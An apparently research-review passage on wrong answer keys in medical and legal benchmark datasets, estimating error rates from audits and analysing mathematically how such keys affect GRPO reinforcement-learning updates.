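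The figures are missing because of an error in the original copying. In one question, a patient's pressure-volume loop "is shown", so a careful reader can tell that a figure is missing. Another question has no such hint. It describes a woman with years of heartburn, a chronic cough, and hand pain that is worse in winter, and the task is to identify the cause of the heartburn. The original included a chest scan showing scarred lungs, which points to a disease that also scars the gullet. The key is correct for both questions as the examiner wrote them, but a model that sees only the text has to guess or rely on weaker clues.

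The 26 questions make up 2% of the test set. The true share of flawed questions must be higher, because Liu and colleagues did not trace the 1,210 questions on which o1 matched the key. If Saab and colleagues' count of 94 flawed questions is right, o1 gave the keyed answer to at least 31 of them, since it missed only 63 questions. Comparing questions with the source also cannot reveal errors that remain uncorrected in the question bank. Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini pointed out a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of the 26 questions, and the later GPT-5.2 Pro did so in only six.

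This method works for MedQA because its questions come from websites that their owners still maintain. Liu and colleagues could not repeat it for MedMCQA, whose questions come from many open websites and books.

### Where twelve models disagree with the key

Nananukul and Kejriwal examined MedMCQA, using models to choose the questions and a model to judge them. They had already run twelve language models on 3,076 questions from four sets: MedQA's test set, 1,000 questions from MedMCQA's development set, 303 practice cases from MedBullets and 500 questions from PubMedQA, which asks for a "yes", "no" or "maybe" answer to a study's research question, based on its abstract.

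They then had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys of 612 of these questions. The sample consisted of all 445 on which the four best models disagreed, all 107 that every model missed and, as a control, 60 drawn at random from those that every model got right. The auditor saw the question, the options and the key, but not the models' answers or which group the question came from. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined all 136 of the auditor's objections and upheld 125.

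| Group | Questions | Flags that stood | Wrong key | Outdated key | Equally good alternative | Ambiguous or otherwise flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four best models disagree | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models miss | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| All twelve models match the key | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor rejected 61% of the keys in the group that every model missed, compared with 13% where the best models disagreed, so agreement among models on an answer other than the key is a useful warning sign. But the auditor called the key simply wrong in only 22 of the 125 flags. In 100, the objection was that the question is ambiguous or that another option is just as good, so much of the apparent error comes from questions that should not have had a single keyed answer.

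Nananukul and Kejriwal give a breakdown by dataset for the 107 questions that every model missed, but not for the flags. These 107 make up 8.4% of the PubMedQA questions, 4.8% of MedMCQA, 1.7% of MedBullets and 0.9% of MedQA. Several of those in MedMCQA have garbled options, such as "All buccal cusp are fo same size" in a dental question. In PubMedQA the usual difficulty is whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe", though some disagreements are starker. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a score of how well patients manage everyday activities, alone adequately measures outcome after a stroke. The key is "yes", and all twelve models answered "no".

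The 125 flags come to 4% of the 3,076 questions, but that is not a reliable error rate for the four sets. No clinician checked the flags, so some may be the auditor's own mistakes. The auditor probably missed other errors, having examined only 60 of the 1,448 questions that every model got right and none of the 1,076 questions outside the three groups. Finding no flaws in those 60 is consistent with a true rate as high as 5%, or about 70 flawed questions among the 1,448.

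A larger control sample would only partly solve the problem. If twelve models give the same wrong answer as the key, a thirteenth may well give it too. Such questions probably exist, since the physicians in Saab and colleagues' study objected to dozens of questions on which Med-Gemini had given the key's answer.

### MedCalc-Bench

In MedCalc-Bench, scripts computed the keys from values that GPT-4 had extracted from patient notes. Ye and colleagues audited the 1,047 test questions in three phases so that physicians would review only the most doubtful cases.

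In the first phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each key using web search. It had the original answer, the extracted values and the description of the calculation. The team ran the check five times per question and flagged a key only if at least four runs rejected it. They flagged 279 keys (26.6%), spread over 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician then picked seven flagged cases in his field and agreed with the flag in every case.

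In the second phase, the same model recomputed every answer from the note and the question alone, using web search and a tool for running code. It could also reply that the note did not support an answer. The team accepted a new key if at least four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came very close. That gave new keys for 887 questions. The runs did not agree on the other 160, so those keys remain unverified. Of the 887 new keys, 220 differed from the original value by more than 5%, and for another 66 the model found that the score could not be computed from the note. Together, these 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set.

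In the third phase, three physicians on the team worked out 50 of the 286 disputed cases, one physician per case. For most of these, they saw neither the original key nor the recomputed one. The original keys matched the physicians' answers in 10 cases (20%), and the recomputed keys matched in 37 (74%). The comparison was lenient, since it counted a one-point difference as a match for whole-number scores under 20.

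Three kinds of failure recurred in the original keys:

- GPT-4 extracted a wrong value from the note. In one case it seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, which gave a level that no living patient could have.
- A script applied the wrong rule. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is, counted one component twice and so inflated the score.
- The question did not suit the patient. One asked for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

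The faulty script is the most worrying of these errors for training because it is systematic, whereas a misread haemoglobin value makes only one key wrong.

Some keys are disputable but not plainly wrong. Many notes cover weeks or months of a patient's care, and the question does not specify whether to compute the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Medical rules also change. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them into an equivalent amount of morphine. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplied daily methadone doses above 60 mg by 12, and the current guidance multiplies them by 4.7. A daily dose of 70 mg therefore converts to 840 mg of morphine under the old rule and 329 mg under the new one. Ye and colleagues found that some US states still publish figures based on the older rule.

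They conclude that at least 27% of the test keys are probably wrong or impossible to compute. The first two phases gave similar results, but both relied on the same model, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Five copies of one model can outvote a random error, but if the model misunderstands a scoring rule, all five are likely to make the same mistake. Three physicians who trained separately are less likely to share a misunderstanding, though they still can.

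A more cautious estimate uses the physicians' review, in which they disagreed with 80% of the original keys they examined. If that rate holds for all 286 disputed questions, about 229 keys are wrong, or 22% of the test set. This could be somewhat too high, because the team chose cases in which the old and new keys were far apart. It could also be too low, because it counts the keys to the 160 unresolved questions as correct. After an earlier review by clinicians, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommended removing only 10.3% of the test questions, but Ye and colleagues say that Wang's team otherwise took the original keys as valid.

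Corrections to this dataset have also been slow to reach its users. Its makers published two revised versions starting in November 2025, and in December they opened a new repository with "Verified" in its name. In their release notes, they mention repairing calculators and replacing patient notes but do not explain in detail how they revised the keys. The MedCalc-Bench scores that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 were closer to those Ye and colleagues obtained with the original version than to those they obtained with the second revision.

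### Examiners' keys and computed keys

About 3% of MedQA's keys are wrong by unanimous vote, compared with roughly 22% of MedCalc-Bench's by the cautious estimate. GPT-4 accounts for only part of the difference. An examiner usually starts with the answer and writes a case that leads to it, including every value the student needs. MedCalc-Bench's makers started with published case reports, which were not written for use with a calculator, and then looked for a score to compute. A human annotator with the same notes would also have met missing values and unclear dates. People also wrote the scripts, so the double counting in the coma score was a human error.

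The language model did add errors of its own, such as the confused laboratory values. A stronger model would make fewer, but the recomputed keys show that some would remain. Even with web search, a code tool and five attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers that differed from the physicians' in 13 of the 50 disputed cases.

The faults in MedQA mostly affect one question at a time, such as a missing figure or an ambiguous sentence, though an outdated guideline could affect several questions on the same disease. A mistake in one of MedCalc-Bench's scripts affects a whole group of questions, but it is easier to repair, because correcting the script corrects every key that depends on it. MedQA's editors would have to fix its questions one by one.

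Using a language model to grade answers can hide some of these errors. *Medmarks* used language models to grade open-ended answers against a reference answer, and reports that some newer models could correct a poor reference. The paper describes this as both a benefit and an issue. A grader that overrules a wrong key gives a fairer reward, but it is then unclear which standard the model is being trained to meet.

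### The training questions

None of these audits examined the training questions of MedQA or MedMCQA. For MedQA, the test set's error rates are a reasonable first guess, because the training and test questions come from the same websites. At those rates, about 295 of the 10,178 training questions would have wrong keys (2.9%), and about 750 would be flawed in some way (7.4%).

There is no comparable basis for guessing the error rate in MedMCQA's training questions. They come from mock tests, whereas Nananukul and Kejriwal's sample consists of real exam questions, so the sample's error rate may be a poor guide to theirs. Garbled options like those in the dental question could be more common in the mock tests, or less common if the companies that sell the tests edited them more carefully.

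MedCalc-Bench is the partial exception. Ye and colleagues also recomputed the keys for about half of its training set, a sample of 5,183 questions chosen to represent all 55 calculators. They obtained new keys for 4,593. For 5.7% of those, or about 260, the model classified the note as not supporting an answer, although the original pipeline had supplied one. They do not report how often the other original keys differ from the new ones. The rate could be higher than in the test set, because the dataset's makers had reviewed the test questions by hand. Ye and colleagues have published the recomputed training keys, so anyone can compare them with the originals.

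## What is known about wrong keys in law question sets?

Few people have measured how often the keys in law question sets are wrong, and most of the samples are small. Gema and colleagues found two wrong keys among 100 of MMLU's professional law questions. Outside MMLU, the most direct figure comes from one lawyer who read 33 Portuguese questions and found four wrong answers.

### Portuguese exams rewritten by GPT-4o

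*LegalBench.PT* (Canaverde, Pires and colleagues, 2025) is a test of Portuguese law built from 341 exams that the University of Lisbon set between 2021 and 2024. Most of the exam questions called for long written answers, which are hard to mark automatically, so the team gave GPT-4o each question with its solution and had it write new multiple-choice, true/false and matching questions with answer keys. This produced 10,951 questions, of which 4,723 remained after the team removed duplicates and questions about specific article numbers. The solutions came from the law school, but GPT-4o chose the options and keys and could have introduced errors in doing so.

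The lawyer, one of the paper's authors, reviewed 33 questions on EU law and civil procedure. Four (12%) had wrong answers, and five more needed better wording or terminology. The 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 3% to 28%, so roughly 160 to 1,300 of the 4,723 keys could be wrong. This estimate assumes that the two fields of law are typical of all 31 in the set.

The team also recruited 22 lawyers to answer samples of the questions, with access to legal texts and the internet. Two lawyers answered each of 350 questions. They agreed on 62% of the questions, and about 11% of the answers they agreed on differed from the key. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that 11% may be the better estimate of the error rate, because it is based on more questions from more fields.

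However, two lawyers can make the same mistake. The lawyers in these pairs scored about 74% on average. If two people each get 26% of true/false questions wrong for unrelated reasons, about 11% of the answers they agree on will be wrong, even when every key is right. For questions with four options, the figure is about 4%. So some of the apparent key errors are probably mistakes by the lawyers.

A follow-up with two of the lawyers also gives some evidence that the true rate of wrong keys is below 11%. They had missed 32 of their 100 questions and commented on 13 of the misses after seeing the keys. They put seven down to their own carelessness and considered six ambiguous, but did not call any of the 13 keys wrong. If 11 of the 100 keys had been wrong, good lawyers would have missed most of those questions, and four or five of the 13 should have had wrong keys. However, the lawyers may have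 been too willing to accept an official-looking answer.

### Corrections to LawBench

LawBench is a Chinese test with 20 tasks. One task has 500 questions that members of the public asked on legal advice websites. A program compares the model's reply to each question with a reference answer in prose. In *From Query to Counsel*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected 340 of the 500 reference answers, or 68%. A language model flagged possible errors and suggested revisions, which legal professionals reviewed line by line.

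Some of the original answers were wrong. According to one, every owner in a building must sign the contract with the management company, but under China's Civil Code a contract lawfully signed by the owners' committee binds all owners. Another was about missed payments, although the question was about recovering a property. Other answers mainly lacked the relevant statute or did not address the question.

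The 68% is not comparable to the share of multiple-choice keys with the wrong letter, because an answer of several sentences can be partly right and an editor can always find something to add. Lu and colleagues used the corrected set to test their own system. Language models helped write the new answers, so a system that writes in a similar style may have an advantage.

*PoliLegalLM* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in another LawBench task, which asks for the text of a given article of law. Some reference answers had never matched their questions, and others were outdated because the law had changed since the dataset was compiled. The team removed the clear mismatches and told the model to answer the remaining questions according to the law as of September 2023. The paper gives no error rate, but it lists 462 questions for this task and 500 for each of the others. If this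 task also began with 500, the team removed 38, or about 8%.

### Bar exams and the examiners' own corrections

Questions taken directly from a bar exam should have fewer wrong keys, because examiners wrote them with one answer in mind and candidates who lose a point to a wrong key have a strong reason to complain.

The best available check of law answer keys comes from *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026), which uses 240 civil and criminal law questions from Taiwan's 2022 and 2025 bar exams. Liao took the answers and governing provisions from two independent commercial solution manuals and checked them against the government's law database. Two questions had extraction defects, and neither manual contradicted any of the other 238 keys. This is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. However, both manuals may have started from the examiners' published answers,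 so their agreement is weaker evidence than 238 fresh legal opinions would be.

Other teams have reviewed bar exam sets for narrower purposes. In *JBE-QA*, Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025) split Japanese bar questions from 2015 to 2024 into 3,464 true/false statements, then corrected by hand any mismatches that their extraction software had introduced. This would catch a miscopied answer but not an examiner's mistake. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* reports that a law student searched for a passage to support each keyed answer in the old American exams in Bar Exam QA. The student might have noticed a wrong key, but the task did not include testing the keys.

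Examiners' decisions are a second possible source of evidence. In several countries, including Brazil, candidates can object to questions after the exam, and the examiners may change a key or annul a question. When Brazil's examiners annul a question, every candidate gets the point.

A count of these decisions would still measure wrong keys imperfectly. Examiners also annul questions for misprints and ambiguity, which would inflate the count. It would also miss some wrong keys, because candidates who gained a point from one have no reason to report it.

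As with MedQA, a dataset that copies its keys from the official source may be out of date and lack these corrections. *Passing the Brazilian OAB Exam* (2017) proposed Brazil's bar exam as a test for legal software. *Linguistic Legal Concept Extraction in Portuguese* (2018), a later paper from the same project, says that the questions and keys came as PDF files from the official exam website. Examiners often publish a provisional key first and a final one after they have ruled on objections, so someone has to check which version a dataset contains. Nobody appears to have published such a check for a public law dataset, or a total of annulled questions that could serve as an error rate.

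The examiners' remedy of giving every answer to an annulled question full credit would also work in training. If every rollout on such a question earned a reward of 1, none would be above the group's average, so GRPO would not reinforce any of them. Keeping the provisional key would reward an answer that the examiners had withdrawn.

### Law questions already used in training

In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese legal exam questions. Most of the questions (26,365) came from the public set *JEC-QA* (2019), and the rest came from a private collection of national judicial exams. The team reviewed the private questions by hand but describes no such review of the much larger public set.

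The reward depends mostly on the key. A matching answer earns 0.9, correct formatting earns 0.1, and a language model can add up to 0.2 for legally sound reasoning. A correctly formatted response with the keyed answer therefore earns 1.0 even if its reasoning is worthless, while one with a different answer earns at most 0.3, however good its reasoning. Huang and colleagues warn that such rewards can pass on the blind spots of an imperfect answer signal.

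The team's choice of questions may have made wrong keys more common. They first had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, answer the questions, and mostly kept well-reasoned responses that matched the key. These became examples for the model to imitate. For reinforcement learning, they drew 4,000 questions from this selected group and 4,000 from the rest. The rest included most of the questions on which DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the key, where wrong keys are most likely. The team also took a tenth of the mismatched responses and had another model write an explanation that supported the keyed answer, even if that answer was a legal error.

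American bar questions have also been used for reinforcement learning. *EvidenceRL* describes GRPO training on 954 questions from Bar Exam QA without filtering, although many of the exams in that collection are decades old. The old questions are also in MMLU's auxiliary training set, so other models may have learned from the same keys.

Shin (2026), in *XLaw-JP-27B*, used official Japanese bar exam keys from 2019 to 2023 to select training examples. The base model answered past questions with a search tool, and Shin fine-tuned it on 150 of the answers that matched the key exactly. The tool searched only the current text of each statute. If a change in the law since the exam had altered the correct answer, Shin's filter would have discarded answers that followed the current text and kept answers that ignored it and matched the old key. This could have affected questions from the 2019 exam,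 because a major revision of Japan's Civil Code took effect in April 2020.

Matching the key also does not show that the model applied the right law. In Liao's experiment, four models answered the criminal law questions and often cited statutes without being asked. In 24% to 42% of their responses, they chose the correct option but did not cite the governing provision. Checking only the answer letter would not reveal whether a model had relied on a repealed law.

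### When the law changes

A legal key is right only for a particular jurisdiction and date. A legislature can suddenly reverse the answer by changing the law, whereas medical keys usually go out of date because doctors have learned something or revised their advice.

A change in the law can make a correct key wrong. In China, drunk driving became a crime on 1 May 2011. Before then, it led only to an administrative penalty. Suppose a 2010 exam asked whether a drunk driver who was stopped by police and had hurt nobody had committed a crime. The correct key was "no". If a developer puts the same question into a training set today without a date, the correct answer is "yes", but the old key would reward only "no".

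Changing every such key to "yes" would create new errors. In one LawBench consultation, a man who had driven drunk in 2011, before it became a crime, asked whether this would affect his child's application to an aviation school. Criminal law generally does not apply retroactively, so what he did is still not a crime, though it would be if he did it today. The original reference answer did not distinguish between conduct before and after the law changed, and Lu and colleagues corrected it. The correct key depends on when the events happened as well as on when the examiner wrote the question.

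An answer key can become wrong when a law is renumbered, even if the rule itself stays the same. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (Bui and Tran Minh, 2026) traces this kind of change in Vietnam's Labor Code. The right to annual leave was in Article 111 of the 2012 code but is in Article 113 of the 2019 code, which has been in force since January 2021. Article 111 now covers weekly breaks, so "111" is no longer the right answer to a question that asks which article governs annual leave. Of the 113 articles that the researchers could match between the two codes, 92 had changed number.

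A 2016 reform in France moved the rule that contracts are binding from Article 1134 of the Civil Code to Article 1103. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) explains that either number can be right in court decisions from 2023 to 2025, depending on when the parties made the contract. China's Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, raises a similar problem. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) distinguishes models that apply the new code to an older case from those that apply an older statute to a new one. *JEC-QA* predates the code, so its keys may encourage the second mistake, though many rules did not change.

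Legal answers can go out of date quickly. Bui and Tran Minh linked 78,361 published answers from a Vietnamese legal website to the laws they cite, and found that 36% of all the answers, and 27% of those published in 2025, cite at least one law no longer in force. Most of these answers cited a law that was valid when the author wrote them, but 8,116 cited one that had already lapsed.

This 36% is not an error rate, because a new law often keeps the old rule. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, 759 questions depend on provisions amended since the court decided the case. The amendments changed the relevant rule for 428 of them (56%) and only the wording for the other 331. The proportion may well differ in other countries and fields of law.

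Outdated keys are a systematic error, since one amendment can affect every question about the same rule. They are unusually easy to repair if the dataset records the exam's date, though a date would not help with a key that was wrong from the start. Adding "answer according to the law in force in May 2010" makes the old drunk-driving key right again. Huang and colleagues dealt with LawBench this way, and the developer could do the same for *JBE-QA*, which records the year of each exam.

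### When lawyers disagree

Competent lawyers can give different answers even when they agree on the jurisdiction and date. The two Portuguese lawyers who discussed their misses thought six of the 13 questions had more than one defensible answer. Canaverde and colleagues applied that proportion to all 32 misses and estimated that about 15 of the 100 questions were ambiguous. The estimate is rough because it relies on two people's comments and assumes the questions they answered "correctly" were clear.

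A lawyer can defend the keyed answer to these questions with a valid argument, but can also defend another option. The questions are flawed, but their keys are not wrong in the way the 2010 drunk-driving key is wrong today. Counting them as wrong keys would exaggerate how often training rewards legally wrong answers.

Examiners can reduce disagreement over the key by specifying which authority to follow. One Japanese question in *JBE-QA* asks candidates to judge statements about equality under the law based on Supreme Court precedent. A scholar who thinks the court was mistaken can still agree with the key, because the question is about what the court held. Without such an instruction, a model may learn from the reward which of two reasonable arguments the examiner preferred.

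## What does a wrong key do to a training update?

A wrong key makes the update favour the keyed answer over the correct one on that question. The effect on the rest of the model depends on how often the model already gives the keyed answer and whether the wrong keys in the dataset share a pattern.

### One question, eight rollouts

In GRPO, each rollout has an advantage, calculated as

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

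The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. It is 0 when all eight rewards are the same, and largest when half the rollouts earn 1 and half earn 0. The algorithm makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every word of a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update affects the reasoning as well as the final letter.

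In the earlier example of the man with pain on urination, the correct answer is chlamydia. If the key is syphilis, and six of the eight rollouts end in chlamydia and two in syphilis, the rewards are six 0s and two 1s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each syphilis rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each chlamydia rollout has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. With the correct key, each chlamydia rollout would have had +0.58 and each syphilis rollout −1.73. With the syphilis key, a rollout that ended in lupus instead of chlamydia would also have had −0.58, because the program only checks whether the answer matches the key.

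The same calculation works for any split. If *k* of *G* rollouts match the key, each match has an advantage of √((*G* − *k*)/*k*) and each of the others has −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)). In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) also proved that the question's whole update equals the contrast between the average matching rollout and the average non-matching one, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. The last column of the table gives this standard deviation.

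| Matches among 8 rollouts | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other rollout | Multiplier for the whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When only one rollout in a group agrees with a wrong key, it is reinforced more strongly than any other in the table. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the one match gains as much as the seven others lose together. Its reward is only 0.875 above the group mean, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges every advantage in the group. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division would shrink the match's advantage nearly threefold in a group of eight.

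When the key is correct, it makes sense to reinforce rare successes strongly. If a model solves a hard question once in eight attempts, that attempt is the one worth learning from. But GRPO weights attempts using only their rewards, and an easy question with a wrong key can produce the same rewards as a hard question with a correct one.

Bay and Yearick's formula shows that the whole update on a question is largest when half the rollouts match the key. With one match in eight, it is two-thirds of that size. A wrong key therefore has its greatest effect when the model already gives the keyed answer about half the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the division as a bias towards questions that are nearly decided, which is true of the rare rollout but not of the whole update.

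Some developers use Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. With it, the update for one match in eight falls to 44% of the update for an even split. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 questions, standard GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88 in the same number of steps. Each question had its own single parameter and a correct key. If some of the hard questions had been wrongly keyed, standard GRPO would have reinforced the wrong answers faster than Dr. GRPO.

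The effect also builds up. After one update in favour of syphilis, the model is slightly more likely to say syphilis the next time it gets the question, so the next group is likely to contain more matches. If nothing else changed the model, this would continue until all eight rollouts ended in syphilis and the updates stopped. In practice, other questions also change the model's parameters. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which also slows the drift.

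### Keys that the model never matches

A question produces no update if no rollout matches its key. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, therefore call a wrong key active if the model has some chance of producing the keyed answer, and inactive if it has none. An active wrong key can teach the wrong answer. An inactive one wastes the computing time spent on the rollouts, and the model doesn't learn what a correct key would have taught it.

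Taken literally, the definition makes nearly every wrong key active, because a language model gives almost any short string some tiny probability. *DE-Venus* (2026), a later training framework that borrows the distinction, treats a key as inactive when the model is merely unlikely to produce it. This reading is more useful, and it makes activity a matter of degree. The next table shows how the effect of a wrong key grows with the chance that any one rollout matches it, for groups of eight rollouts. It gives the average update across all groups, including those that produce no update, as a percentage of the average when that chance is 50%.

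| Chance that one rollout matches the wrong key | Chance of at least one match in eight | Average update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 6% |
| 5% | 34% | 25% |
| 25% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | over 99% | 100% |

A rollout that matches an unlikely wrong key gets a large advantage, but such matches are rare, so the wrong answer gets little reinforcement overall. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) makes this argument about speech recognition, where one model learns from another's imperfect transcripts. It calls the mechanism "self-limiting rather than self-correcting", because rollouts that contain the error are still rewarded for it. Training a model to imitate the keyed answers has no such limit, because it pushes the model towards every wrong key, including those it would never have produced.

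The limit protects a model much better when it must write a number than when it picks a letter. Suppose the answer to a chemistry problem is 37 but somebody typed 73. A model could give thousands of different wrong numbers, and nothing favors 73, so the key is probably inactive. If somebody types C instead of B in a four-option question, the wrong key is one of only three wrong options, and the examiner probably wrote it to tempt people who half know the subject. Even a model guessing at random would have a 90% chance of matching it at least once in eight rollouts.

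A model that is certain of the correct option may never choose another one, so even a wrong four-option key can be inactive in practice. Conversely, a model can easily match some wrong numeric keys. If a MedCalc-Bench script used an outdated formula, a model that learned the same formula from old web pages will arrive at the keyed number, and the 5% tolerance also accepts nearby answers.

Yang and colleagues trained only on free-response maths problems, so their results don't show what share of wrong keys is active in a multiple-choice set. They found it hard to create active keys even on purpose. If a model gave the keyed wrong answer half the time on each of 400 questions, there would be only a 21% chance that every question produced at least one match in eight rollouts. They therefore changed the keys during training to wrong answers the model had just given. This is harsher than training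 on a real dataset, whose keys stay the same.

Wrong keys that come from a model's own mistakes affect its training about as much as fixed keys can. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a maths model on questions whose keys were all its own earlier errors. It earned 149% more reward on average than it did with correct keys, because it was already inclined to give those answers. This matters for datasets like MedCalc-Bench, because a model in training may misread a patient note in the same way as the model that helped to make the key.

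### Why random errors mostly average out

A wrongly keyed question always rewards the wrong answer, but a model trains on thousands of questions with shared parameters, so what it learns from the correctly keyed ones can carry over to the wrongly keyed ones. Looking at rewards across the whole dataset is the simplest way to see how much error this can offset.

Suppose every question has four options, and call the noise rate, the share of questions with a wrong key, ε. Suppose also that each wrong key is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options. The true option then earns the reward on 1 − ε of the questions, and any given wrong option earns it on ε/3. The gap between them is

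(1 − ε) − ε/3 = 1 − 4ε/3.

The gap is 1 when all keys are right. At a noise rate of 3%, roughly the rate that doctors found in MedQA's test questions, it is 0.96. At 50% it is 0.33, and it reaches zero at 75%, when the keys are no better than letters drawn at random. Below 75%, choosing the true option earns more reward on average than any other policy. With fewer options, the gap reaches zero at a lower noise rate. For true/false questions it is 1 − 2ε, which reaches zero at 50%.

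GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowers the threshold somewhat, because it gives extra weight to rare matches. In a group of ten rollouts where seven choose the true option and one chooses each of the three others, the seven each have an advantage of +0.65 if the key is right and −0.33 if it is wrong. Their average advantage falls to zero when 66% of the keys are wrong, compared with 75% without the division. Both figures are far above the error rates that auditors have reported for ordinary exam questions.

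Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a more general version of this result. They describe an imperfect reward by two rates. The false positive rate is the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward, and the false negative rate is the chance that a correct answer doesn't. Their measure of reward quality is

*J* = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate.

With random errors in four-option keys, the false negative rate is ε and the false positive rate is ε/3, so *J* is 1 − 4ε/3, the same as the gap. Rad and colleagues modelled GRPO as a competition between correct and incorrect ways of answering a question. In their model, the probability of an incorrect answer shrinks towards zero when *J* is positive, stays the same when *J* is zero, and grows towards one when *J* is negative. A lower positive *J* only slows learning. At *J* = 0.5, training takes roughly twice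 as many steps to reach the same point as it would with an error-free key.

On this theory, a 3% noise rate in MedQA would cost a developer about 4% more training. That would be a trivial price.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the rewards. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

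| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results change direction at *J* = 0, as the theory predicts. They are less clear about whether noise lowers the final score or only slows learning, because the runs lasted only two passes through the data and the noisier ones had not caught up with the clean run by the end. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the curves would have settled. The two runs at *J* = 0.3 also ended at different scores, and false positives did more harm than false negatives. That is some reason to worry less about law questions with two defensible answers, which mainly cause false negatives, than about questions whose keys are wrong.

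### A wrong key gives the same reward every time

Rad and colleagues drew each flip independently, so two rollouts with the same answer to the same problem could get different rewards, which would not happen with a wrong key. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also flips the reward of each response at random in its synthetic tests. If a program did that on the urination question, with a 20% chance of a flip, a rollout that answered chlamydia would still get the reward four times out of five. Over enough passes, the model would learn the correct answer from that question.

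A wrong key never rewards the correct answer. Every rollout that answers chlamydia earns 0 and every rollout that answers syphilis earns 1, on every pass through the data. If the model gives only those two answers, this question has a false negative rate of 100%, a false positive rate of 100% and a *J* of −1. Rad and colleagues' equation then predicts that the model will get worse at it. Zhu and Kang similarly object to the random-flip model because real annotation errors depend on the question and are hard to predict.

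Any recovery on the wrongly keyed question has to come from other questions. Yang and colleagues' theory includes this effect explicitly. They ask when the correct answer will gain on the wrong one even on the questions whose keys are wrong, in the early part of training. Their threshold for the noise rate is

γ*C* / (γ*C* + *N*),

where *C* and *N* are the average sizes of the advantages on soundly and wrongly keyed questions, and γ measures how much a lesson from a sound question improves the correct answer on a wrongly keyed one. The theorem assumes that the wrong keys are active and that the model starts out favouring the correct answers.

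If *C* and *N* are equal and lessons carry over in full (γ = 1), the threshold is 50%. If γ is 0.1, it falls to 9%. These values of γ are only illustrations, but because the threshold depends on γ, no single tolerable noise rate could apply to every dataset. Practice at algebra probably helps with most other algebra problems, but knowing which antibiotic suits one infection may help little with a question about tuberculosis, and even less with one about contract law. A dataset of loosely connected facts could therefore have a much lower threshold than the maths sets on which researchers usually test these methods.

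Most developers don't need a model to recover the correct answers to wrongly keyed questions, because it can improve at medicine as a whole while learning a few wrong answers. Whether those wrong answers matter depends on what else the model learned along with them.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Training updates from randomly wrong labels tend to cancel out, while those from correct labels add up. Studies of image classifiers found this before RLVR existed. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) describes an experiment by Rolnick and colleagues in which classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy even though noisy labels outnumbered the original data by 100 to 1. The errors don't cancel out if the wrong labels are consistently related to features of the input.

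Outdated medical keys are related in that way. Suppose 40 questions in a training set of 10,000 ask for the morphine equivalent of a methadone dose, and 30 of their keys follow the outdated US rule. If every other key is correct, the noise rate for the whole set is 0.3%. On those 40 questions, however, following the old rule earns the reward three times as often as following the current one. The other 9,960 questions can't correct this because none of them involves the conversion.

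When all the wrong keys agree, the reward gap is 1 − 2ε instead of 1 − 4ε/3, so the wrong rule earns more reward than the right one once it accounts for more than half the keys on its topic. In this example, ε is 75% and the gap is −0.5. The figures are invented, but the audits found errors of this kind, such as the double counting in MedCalc-Bench's coma score. If that error affected every coma score and the 55 calculators had equal shares of the questions, all the keys on that topic would be wrong, but under 2% of the keys in the whole set would be.

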